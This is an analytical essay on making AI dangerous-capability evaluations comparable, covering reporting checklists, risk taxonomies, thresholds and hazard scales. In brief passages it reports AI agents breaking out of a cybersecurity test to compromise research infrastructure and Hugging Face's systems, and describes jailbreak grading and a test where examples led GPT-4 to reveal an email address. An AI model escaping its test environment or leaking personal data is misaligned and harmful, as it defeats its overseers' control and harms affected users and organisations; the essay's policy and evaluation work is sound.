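UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight general points that the members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe each test separately and report how uncertain the results are. But participants in the San Diego talks had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, what information evaluators should keep secret, or whether every evaluation needs an account of how the tested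 ability could lead to harm.

The July 2026 guidance was the network's first document on best practice, and members completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is meant for outside evaluators and builds on NIST's draft on automated benchmarks. It does not cover uplift trials, safeguard tests, the interpretation of results or the problems of testing agents, the last of which is left to other guides. Company thresholds for weapons and hacking depend heavily on these omitted topics. Agents are the next priority, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

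The members also have national aims. NIST (2026) promised that the American testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for better measurement. These aims are more likely to conflict over a test that could show one country's models are unsafe to sell in another than over how to calculate a confidence interval.

### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

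The network left the question of report templates open, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a detailed template, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, as a proposed standard for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. They came from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

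STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat model the test is relevant to |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who wrote the marking scheme |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the company tested, and with which safeguards |
| Performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
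| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, and how much time they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the company's conclusion |

No more than 23 criteria normally apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For instance, three apply if people grade the answers and another three if a model does.

A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it contains only the required minimum, and nothing otherwise. If a company used 48 questions from a test of 100, it would get half a point for reporting that it used 48. For the full point, it would also have to give the original total and explain how it chose the questions, because choosing unusually easy ones would produce a misleading score.

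Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's creators have published human experts' scores, the company must repeat them in its report so that readers can find all the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

### What the published reports left out

None of the three reports examined in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) was sufficient by that standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

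The companies omitted different information. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. None of them gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have disproved its conclusions.

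One omission hid an improvement. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later gave both models the harder version, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format had probably just stopped distinguishing between them.

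Reed and colleagues also added the missing human scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than experts on three tests and about as well on the other three. This comparison is much more informative than Google's comparison with earlier Gemini models. However, the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, which probably makes Gemini look better against the experts than it was. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

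These findings cover three reports published before STREAM. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied. To reduce bias, two raters scored most tests separately before all three settled any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They still expect that reasonable people would score some items differently.

The total score can also mislead, because every criterion has equal weight. A company loses the same point for not predicting its next model's performance as for not revealing which safeguards were active during a test. The second omission is usually far more serious, since a model might score low on the test only because its safeguards made it refuse to answer.

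A company can give its model a poor test, such as ten easy multiple-choice questions, and still get full marks for reporting if it describes every detail. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting and should not be used to judge whether a model is safe. A full report would at least let a reader see that the test was poor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a checklist like this would help officials notice what a summary leaves out.

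The first version of STREAM does not cover uplift trials, for which McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice. They suggest borrowing from CONSORT, the medical guidelines for reporting randomised trials.

### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Publishing some of the information on the checklist could help an attacker, so STREAM allows a company to black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the question is. The company can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its report. It then loses no points for keeping the details from the public.

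This arrangement protects secrets, but readers have to trust the independent body, and two such statements do not make two companies' results comparable. If one institute checked both companies' tests, it could at least say whether their conditions were similar. Evaluators can also publish reports independently of the developers, as SecureBio has done for models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

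According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous question sets and successful ways of defeating safeguards. The rule is easy to apply to a list of questions about weapons but harder to apply to elicitation, because a full account of how testers got the best performance from a model may also serve as instructions for misusing it.

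Publication is also a slow way to warn the people who need to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a system for private reporting, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as an AI company or an independent researcher, would report a dangerous ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger, before the public learned of the ability.

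Suppose a company discovers before release that its model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. Under this system, the coordinator would alert the agency responsible for energy, which could work with the company to find and fix those flaws using the same model. The company's report would be useful even if nobody knew exactly how its test compared with a rival's.

The system would still need a shared definition of what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions were too vague. Companies afraid of being punished for not reporting might flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might report nothing because they weren't sure the law would protect them. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and recommended that NIST or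 another body develop a common language for describing reports and ranking their urgency. They did not try to solve the problem of unreliable tests.

The G7 countries have a more general reporting scheme under their Hiroshima AI Process, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, launched in February 2025. Companies voluntarily answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, protect their models and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover general practices, so a reader can learn that two companies both use outside testers, but not whether those testers gave their models the same number of attempts. This makes the scheme better for comparing how companies organise their work than for comparing their models.

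Government secrecy also limits comparison. The joint exercises relied mostly on public benchmarks and open models, so the members had little to hide from one another. The American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, but the National Security Agency could let a trusted foreign institute run it without publishing the questions. France did something similar in the second exercise, when it supplied a cyber benchmark that it had developed for internal use and the British institute ran Mistral Large on it.

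## Catalogues and taxonomies of AI risk

A checklist like STREAM helps readers interpret a test, but only after someone has decided which risk to test for. To help with that decision, researchers have written taxonomies, which are ordered sets of named and defined risk categories. There are now dozens of taxonomies, and they divide up the risks in different ways, so two reports on "biological risk" may not be about the same thing.

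### How MIT collected 1,725 risks

Researchers led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland have put many of these taxonomies into one database. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A search in April 2024 and follow-up work produced 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising records first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added 31 that experts recommended.

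The team copied each document's risks in the original wording where possible. It then tried to fit them into an existing classification and changed the classification wherever they didn't fit. It did this twice, because some documents sort risks by cause and others by kind of harm.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, which contain 24 subdomains.

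The average source document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. A company that used a typical published taxonomy as its checklist could therefore overlook two-thirds of the subdomains. This is a good reason to have a shared catalogue, even if nobody adopts it as a standard.

The catalogue doesn't rank the risks, because it doesn't record their likelihood or severity. The team also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so specialist studies of biological weapons are missing. One person classified each risk, with some discussion, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

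### Where misuse belongs

Most deliberate misuse falls under "Malicious actors & misuse", which has a subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the causal taxonomy would classify the risk as caused by a human, intentional, and occurring after the chatbot's release.

But the domain for AI safety and failures has a subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", that also covers weapons development. The team put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so a warning about "terrorists using AI to design a pathogen" would probably go under misuse, and one about "models able to design pathogens" under dangerous capabilities. A researcher who searched only the misuse domain could miss the second warning, although both concern the same danger.

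The numbering can also mislead. Weapons are subdomain 4.2 in the published paper but 4.3 on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.2 is fraud. A company that reported "no serious risk under 4.2" could mean either weapons or fraud.

### One risk under several names

The labels vary much more between the source documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) summarises nine documents the team added that December. They include Chin's 2025 study of catastrophic risks, Tang and colleagues' work on AI agents that do scientific research, and the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. All three cover help with a biological weapon, but under different headings.

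Two taxonomies designed for testing do the same. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry benchmark with 12 hazard categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presents the classification that Eticas, an AI auditing company, uses in its work.

| Taxonomy | Where help with a biological weapon would go | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
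| Slattery and colleagues | "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", or "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" | Malware and autonomous weapons, or deception and persuasion |
| Chin | "CBRN threats" | Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Tang and colleagues | Biological risks, with the user's intent recorded separately | Biological risks that the user did not intend |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse | Every other kind of misuse |
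| Ghosh and colleagues | "Indiscriminate weapons" | Other weapons of mass harm |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | "Harmful Misuse", within "Security and Misuse" | Other intentional harm and dual use |

These labels have different meanings, so results under one can't be converted into results under another. Suppose a test has 100 questions about indiscriminate weapons, 30 of them about biology, and a model gives unacceptable answers to six of the 100. Its failure rate on biology could be anything from zero to 20 per cent. A government that wanted to know about biological weapons would need the results for each question.

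The categories differ partly because people wrote them for different purposes. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that many general taxonomies grew out of the need to label AI incidents. One collection of AI incidents has more than 2,200 from media reports. A taxonomy based on past incidents is useful for recording common failures, but it may have little detail about a catastrophe that has never happened.

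### A single list with a test attached

AILuminate combines a standard list of hazards with a standard test. MLCommons, a non-profit association known for measuring the speed of AI systems, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, which makes tools for testing AI. A working group open to anyone chose the 12 hazards by consensus, including violent crime, privacy, hate and indiscriminate weapons.

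The test sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Specially trained AI models judge whether each answer breaks the written standard, and people check a small share of these judgements. The chatbot gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons keeps another set hidden so developers can't train for it.

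The benchmark applies the same test and the same definition of indiscriminate weapons to every chatbot, so customers can compare the grades. They can't compare the companies' own thresholds for weapons in this way. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark, which may encourage other companies to use it, although AI developers also have an interest in a test that their products can pass.

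The benchmark is less useful for judging a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. Version 1.0 tests one prompt and one answer at a time, while an attacker could split a project into 20 harmless-looking questions. It also tests the chatbot with its safeguards in place, so a highly capable model could score well by refusing to answer, as it could under xAI's limit on restricted queries. The list also has no separate category for cyberattacks, so a model's hacking ability would not get its own grade.

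Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the limits of single-prompt tests and warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. Their benchmark suits a business choosing a chatbot for its customers. A government deciding whether a new model could help someone build a weapon would also need capability evaluations and uplift trials.

### Translating between lists

A crosswalk maps the terms of one scheme to those of another, so each organisation can keep its own list. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) describes one that IBM built around its own taxonomy, which groups risks by where they arise, such as in a model's input data or its answers. IBM's free software, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores this taxonomy alongside others, including those from MIT and NIST, and records how their entries relate. Users can also add their own lists.

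For example, IBM's entry for "hallucination", in which a model produces false statements, links to "confabulation" in NIST's framework and "overreliance" in a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Confabulation is nearly the same problem, whereas overreliance means that people trust a model too much. Both links are useful, but a reader who treated the linked terms as synonyms would confuse a model's error with a person's failure to notice it.

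A crosswalk therefore needs to record the kind of match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their taxonomy to 18 outside frameworks and label each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. Their entry for discrimination against protected groups has ten matches, none of them exact. One match is a clause in an international standard that requires a company to assess its system's impact, which is a procedure rather than a harm.

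Even well-labelled matches can mislead when combined. "Biological weapons" and "chemical weapons" are both narrower than "indiscriminate weapons", but they don't match each other. If one company tested its model on biology and another on chemistry, a crosswalk could link both results to "indiscriminate weapons". That would help a reader find the two reports, but it would not make their scores comparable.

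The main advantage of a central list is that it saves work. Connecting every pair among 18 frameworks would take 153 crosswalks, while connecting each to the list takes only 18. However, somebody has to update those crosswalks whenever a framework changes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues still do this by hand and describe their matches as tentative.

A crosswalk can also show what a list leaves out. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, but did not cover intellectual property. They reported this gap rather than invent a weak match, because an auditor who knows about it can look for another framework.

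They think different groups need different taxonomies, rather than one that everyone adopts. In their view, researchers need a comprehensive catalogue, developers need categories that follow the stages of building a system, policymakers can work from broad principles, and auditors need risks specific enough to test.

### From a named risk to a grade

One of Galdon Clavell and colleagues' two main criticisms of existing catalogues is that they mix levels of abstraction. MIT's database, for example, has separate entries for "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams". In their terms, the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third an underlying cause. An auditor measures harms, looks for mechanisms and recommends changes to causes, so a list that puts all three on the same level gives little guidance about what to do.

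MIT's taxonomy has the same problem because it places biological weapons under both weapons, which are a means of harm, and dangerous capabilities, which could contribute to harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept that collecting everything leads to some inconsistency, since the MIT team kept the categories its sources used.

Their other criticism is that almost all taxonomies list risks without showing how to measure them. A company can learn from a catalogue that a model might leak personal data, but not how to test for leaks or how many would be serious. AILuminate is one exception. Galdon Clavell and colleagues name another, AIR-Bench, a safety test based on 314 risks from laws and company policies.

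They demonstrate their own method with published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The testers put a person's email address into the conversation and tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did when they only asked for it. It revealed the address in 51 per cent of trials after they showed it one example of a model giving away an address, and in 84 per cent after three examples.

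Eticas converts these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst score determines the grade, so the model gets the lowest grade, E. Averaging the three rates would give 45 per cent and hide that the model resisted a simple request but not a slightly more persistent user.

Eticas is stricter about personal data that a model memorised during training. The highest severity begins at 30 per cent rather than 60, because the user has no reason to expect the data to be there. The same test result can therefore receive different grades depending on how the harm occurs.

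The example shows that an auditor can follow explicit steps from a named risk to a grade. But Eticas calls the severity bands a first attempt, and it has tried the full process only on privacy and bias. It also does not publish most of its other thresholds. Another auditor could use Eticas's misuse category but grade the same model on a different scale.

Help with a biological weapon would be harder to grade than leaked email addresses. An auditor can count leaks directly, but would need both an uplift trial and an estimate of the likely attacks to score the severity of help with a weapon.

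### Thresholds for a few risks

Assessors can also set thresholds without first agreeing on a complete list of risks. For *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed existing taxonomies and chose not to recommend an exhaustive one. They found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks are intolerable, and they think the decision is partly subjective and should reflect a society's own values. They advise starting with a limited number of scenarios because a model of every possible one would be extremely difficult to build.

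The researchers selected eight categories: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, persuasion, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. These overlap with the EU code's four systemic risks but cover a wider range. Even this short list was hard to settle. The first draft, in November 2024, covered only misuse of a model's abilities. After workshops and outside comments, the researchers widened it to include gradual harms to society.

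They have not given up on shared lists altogether. They want governments and outside experts to list risks as fully as they can, and to standardise taxonomies where feasible. But they see no reason to delay action until that work is complete, and they call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Their main recommendations are to:

- leave a margin of safety, for example by setting the limit for an openly published model halfway to the level of a human expert
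- compare a model with ordinary tools such as web searches, and not only with other models, to avoid the "boiling frog" problem
- act when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe
- run a larger trial if the confidence interval for a result overlaps the threshold
- ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because attackers can often get past or remove them
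- consult people outside the AI industry, including experts on national security and human rights

Some of these recommendations would be very strict in practice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a threshold halfway to the experts' average would be about 11 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 scored four times that in 2025. A government that applied the rule to this test would probably have to restrict open publication of any model close to the frontier.

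The definition of "substantial" also needs more work. Raman and colleagues define it as "greater than detectable", but what researchers can detect depends on the size of their trial. If 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI, an increase would have to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 people in each group. With 2,000 in each group, about 2 points would be enough. A company could avoid a "substantial" result by running a smaller trial. Governments could prevent this by setting in advance the smallest increase that matters and requiring trials large enough to detect it.

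### What clearer terms could achieve

Assessors also use inconsistent terms for the measures that reduce risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 such measures from 13 documents, including NIST guidance, a draft of the EU code and an earlier Californian bill. It sorts 98 per cent of the measures into four categories: governance, technical security, day-to-day operations, and transparency.

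They found that "risk management" and "red teaming" each referred to different actions, by different people, in different documents. If a law required red teaming without defining it, one company might pay biologists to question its model for a month, another might have a second AI model write hostile prompts overnight, and both could claim to have complied.

The 13 documents were a selection of widely discussed ones, not the result of a full search. NIST and the British government supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the number in each category partly reflects what those two chose to write about. Neither limitation undermines the finding about terminology, because even a few prominent documents can confuse readers if they use the same words differently.

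AI security experts see clearer terms as a useful but fairly small improvement. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior specialists, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities by importance. Seven other experts estimated how difficult each would be. The researchers calculated each priority's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing about it.

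The experts ranked a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness and did not include it among the ten most important priorities. They ranked several practical projects as more cost-effective, including detailed specifications for red-teaming, which came second. Those specifications would also help make test results comparable, which a glossary alone cannot do.

The ranking reflects the views of a small group and concerns AI security rather than every kind of dual-use risk. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and disclosed that the company could profit from several of the recommendations, including the one on red-teaming.

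Gekker and colleagues suggest a public glossary that its editors keep up to date. They warn against standardising terms too early, because people sometimes use a word differently for good reasons. A glossary could settle whether "novice" includes a biology graduate, for instance, but not which baseline a company should use.

### A vocabulary for attacks on AI

NIST has maintained a shared vocabulary for a narrower subject, attacks on AI systems. It published a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November and invited comments until 18 December. The draft, which builds on an earlier NIST series, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

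This is manageable partly because engineers can often establish such facts without agreeing on how much harm an attack would cause. If someone corrupts a model's training data, for example, two engineers can agree on what happened and when, even if they disagree about how serious the damage is. NIST also uses terms consistent with the existing research literature, so specialists don't have to learn new ones.

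Regular revision helps too. NIST includes the year in each edition's number, so a reader can tell which version of a definition a report used. One agency is responsible for the text, but some authors come from a university, a company and the UK AI Security Institute. Others can point out unclear or outdated terms through public comments.

NIST's vocabulary covers only part of dual-use risk because it mainly describes attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that people carry out with them. If someone tricked a model into giving advice about a biological weapon, an assessor could use NIST's terms to describe the trick, but would need another way to judge how much the advice would help.

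## Proposals for a common hazard scale and government standards

NIST's vocabulary gives engineers common terms for describing attacks, but it has no grades for how dangerous a model is. In 2026, several proposals called for governments to set such grades or the standards behind them. The most direct, an unsigned American policy paper titled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a national scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level.

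### A scale with safeguards attached

According to the paper, AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI developers define their own hazard levels with almost no oversight. The paper argues that regulators therefore can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts have trouble deciding who is liable.

NIST would write the scale with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into practice.

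Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. They would review only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to document their risk assessments, allow independent testing before deployment and disclose known risks. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability.

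The complaint is partly right. OpenAI already attaches safeguards to its levels, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to do the same, but no two companies have to use the same levels. The paper leaves the hardest questions to the agencies: how many levels there should be, what evidence would place a model in one, and whether assessors should judge the model with or without its safeguards. It names nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as examples to follow.

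### How nuclear facilities get a category

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident could cause significant harm beyond the site in Category 1, across the site in Category 2, and only close to the accident in Category 3. Category 1 consists mainly of large reactors. For most other facilities, the operator compares the amount of each radioactive substance with limits in a department standard, DOE-STD-1027.

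These limits come from estimates of radiation dose. Category 3 begins at roughly the amount that could expose someone 30 metres from a release to 10 rem, about as much as an American gets from natural sources in 30 years. The 1992 edition set that amount at 8.4 grams for plutonium-239.

If a building contains several substances, the operator divides each amount by its limit and adds the results. A building with 5 grams of plutonium-239 and half the limit of another substance would have a total of 5 ÷ 8.4 + 0.5, or about 1.1. Any total of 1 or more puts the building in Category 3, even if no single substance reaches its limit.

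The operator must ignore ventilation filters, fire sprinklers and other safety features when working out the category, so the result describes the hazard before safeguards. Facilities in all three categories need a detailed safety analysis, which the department must approve.

### How laboratories choose a biosafety level

Two American health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, describe four biosafety levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level is a set of working practices, equipment and building features. Level 1 is an ordinary laboratory for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 adds controlled airflow and self-closing double doors, for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled. At Level 4, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits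 with their own air supply.

Laboratories choose a biosafety level by judgment, not by formula. They consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what work their staff plan to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the CDC let laboratories run routine tests on patients' samples at Level 2 but told them to grow the virus only at Level 3, because growing it produced much more of it.

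The manual also has a rule for uncertainty. If a laboratory finds a microbe closely related to one that requires Level 4, it handles the new microbe at Level 4 until there is enough evidence to confirm or change that level.

### How analysts score software flaws

Computer security analysts rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the policy paper doesn't mention. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet and how much data the attacker could steal. Each answer has a number, and a formula turns the numbers into a score from 0 to 10.

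In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable program has two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that an attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable. A high loss counts as 0.56. The other four letters describe the route of the attack, its difficulty, the access rights the attacker needs first, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file.

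Suppose anyone on the internet can easily take complete control of a program, with no account and no help from a user. The impact score is about 5.87 and the exploitability score is about 3.89. Their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 9.8, which is rated "critical". If the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the same computer, the overall score falls to 7.8, or "high".

The formula looks more exact than it is, because FIRST chose its constants so that the scores would roughly match experts' judgements of which flaws were worse. In version 4.0, FIRST dropped the formula and based the scores on experts' direct comparisons between groups of flaws. But analysts normally publish their answers with the score, so a reader who disagrees with it can trace the disagreement to a particular answer. FIRST also warns that the score measures severity rather than risk, and offers a separate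 system for estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

The AI industry has begun to copy this approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easily someone can use them.

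A jailbreak suits such a scale better than a whole model because it is a specific defect that other testers can try to reproduce. But an assessor still has to know what the model can do without safeguards before grading the capability the jailbreak unlocks.

### What a model lacks

| | Nuclear category | Biosafety level | CVSS score | AI hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the grade | A facility | Planned work with a microbe | A flaw in a program | A model, perhaps in a particular setting |
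| Main evidence | Amounts of radioactive material | Severity, spread, treatments and procedures | Answers to fixed questions | Capability tests and uplift trials |
| Who assigns it | The operator, with government approval | The laboratory and its institution | The software maker or outside analysts | The developer, at present |

A nuclear operator can weigh plutonium, but AI has no equivalent quantity. The nearest substitute, the computing power used in training, is a poor guide to danger. A model's danger is also less fixed than plutonium's. Its measured ability can rise when testers improve their prompts, and its real ability can rise after release if another company gives it new tools.

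The nuclear rule for adding up substances would not work for AI models either. An operator can add quantities of plutonium and tritium, each as a fraction of its limit, because both limits represent a dose of radiation. Being halfway to a biological threshold and halfway to a cyber threshold does not make a model dangerous overall, because the two dangers have no common unit. A hazard scale would need a separate level for each kind of danger, and a single number for a model would not show which safeguards it needed.

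Biosafety depends on a fairly stable list of microbes. Researchers discover new ones, but smallpox has much the same properties every year, so a laboratory can rely on decades of work by others. AI companies release models every few months, so an agency that took half a year to classify one might finish after its successor was released. A high-security laboratory can also contain a microbe, but a company can't recall model weights it has published.

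Biosafety also grew out of records of what had gone wrong. By 1976, the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of laboratory-acquired infection. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident, which suggested that infections were also spreading by invisible routes such as airborne droplets, and that laboratories needed to control their air as well as prevent spills.

AI has a much shorter record, which covers some hazards better than others. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and had no instruction to attack Hugging Face. Officials could use this case to check whether a draft scale would have rated those agents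 high for cyberattacks or loss of control. They have no comparable case for biological weapons, so that part of the scale would depend on trials and expert judgement.

### What still carries over

Assessors could adopt some features of the older systems without weighing anything. For example, they could grade a model's hazard without counting its safeguards, as nuclear operators do with facilities. A developer that improved its filters would then have a better case for release, but the model's hazard level would stay the same. A government comparing two models would also know that both levels described inherent hazard.

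Company frameworks differ on what developers should do when testers cannot rule out that a model has reached a hazard level. A common scale could settle this by adapting the biosafety rule for uncertain microbes, so that the developer would apply that level's safeguards until better evidence arrived. Those safeguards could deny defenders useful help in the meantime. The level would also need a label such as "provisional" to show that it had not been confirmed.

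Assessors could borrow from CVSS the practice of publishing the answers used to calculate a score. For an AI model, these might include who received its help, what the comparison group used and how many attempts testers allowed. Two institutes that disagreed about a model's hazard level could then check whether they had tested different things.

Organisations often use CVSS severity scores to make decisions, although the scores leave out how likely an attack is. Under payment-card industry rules, for instance, a merchant normally fails its security scan if the scan finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. This gives software makers a strong reason to argue for a score below 4.0. An AI developer would have a far stronger reason to dispute its model's hazard level if the next level required it to delay a major release.

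### Who would write the standard

The policy paper gives the job to government agencies, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants binding rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents her six principles as a basis for legislation and executive action. Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, developer accountability and "continuous independent testing" among them. Continuous testing would suit AI better than a single grade at release because it could catch abilities that a model gained later from new tools.

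Another group of senators has discussed a "duty of care". Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a debate over letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would not require agreement on hazard levels first. But officials would still have to decide what was reasonable, and without a shared scale they would probably compare a company with its rivals. Weak tests might then count as reasonable care if every company ran them.

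Americans also disagree about whether a federal standard should replace state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's plan, argues that it must, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Many consumer and AI safety groups want a federal minimum that states may exceed. A single law would spare companies from comparing California's definitions with New York's, but if Congress chose a poor definition, no state could try a better one.

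Congress is unlikely to settle this before 2027. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), which improves the prospects for ideas like Cantwell's, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

AI companies have meanwhile considered writing standards themselves. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI standards body without that legal backing could publish a common scale quickly but couldn't make companies use it.

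Companies also know more than most officials about how their tests work, and they have compared their approaches. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) surveyed the risks and thresholds that company frameworks had in common, though it noted that risks, threat models and thresholds varied. More than a year later, the companies still use different levels, so knowing about the differences has not been enough to remove them.

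OpenAI supports mandatory rules that depend on a model's capabilities and can change over time. It also promises to work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) calls for common measurements, common incident-reporting procedures, and a way to make national and international standards fit together. The proposal covers AI systems that improve themselves (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026), and OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work.

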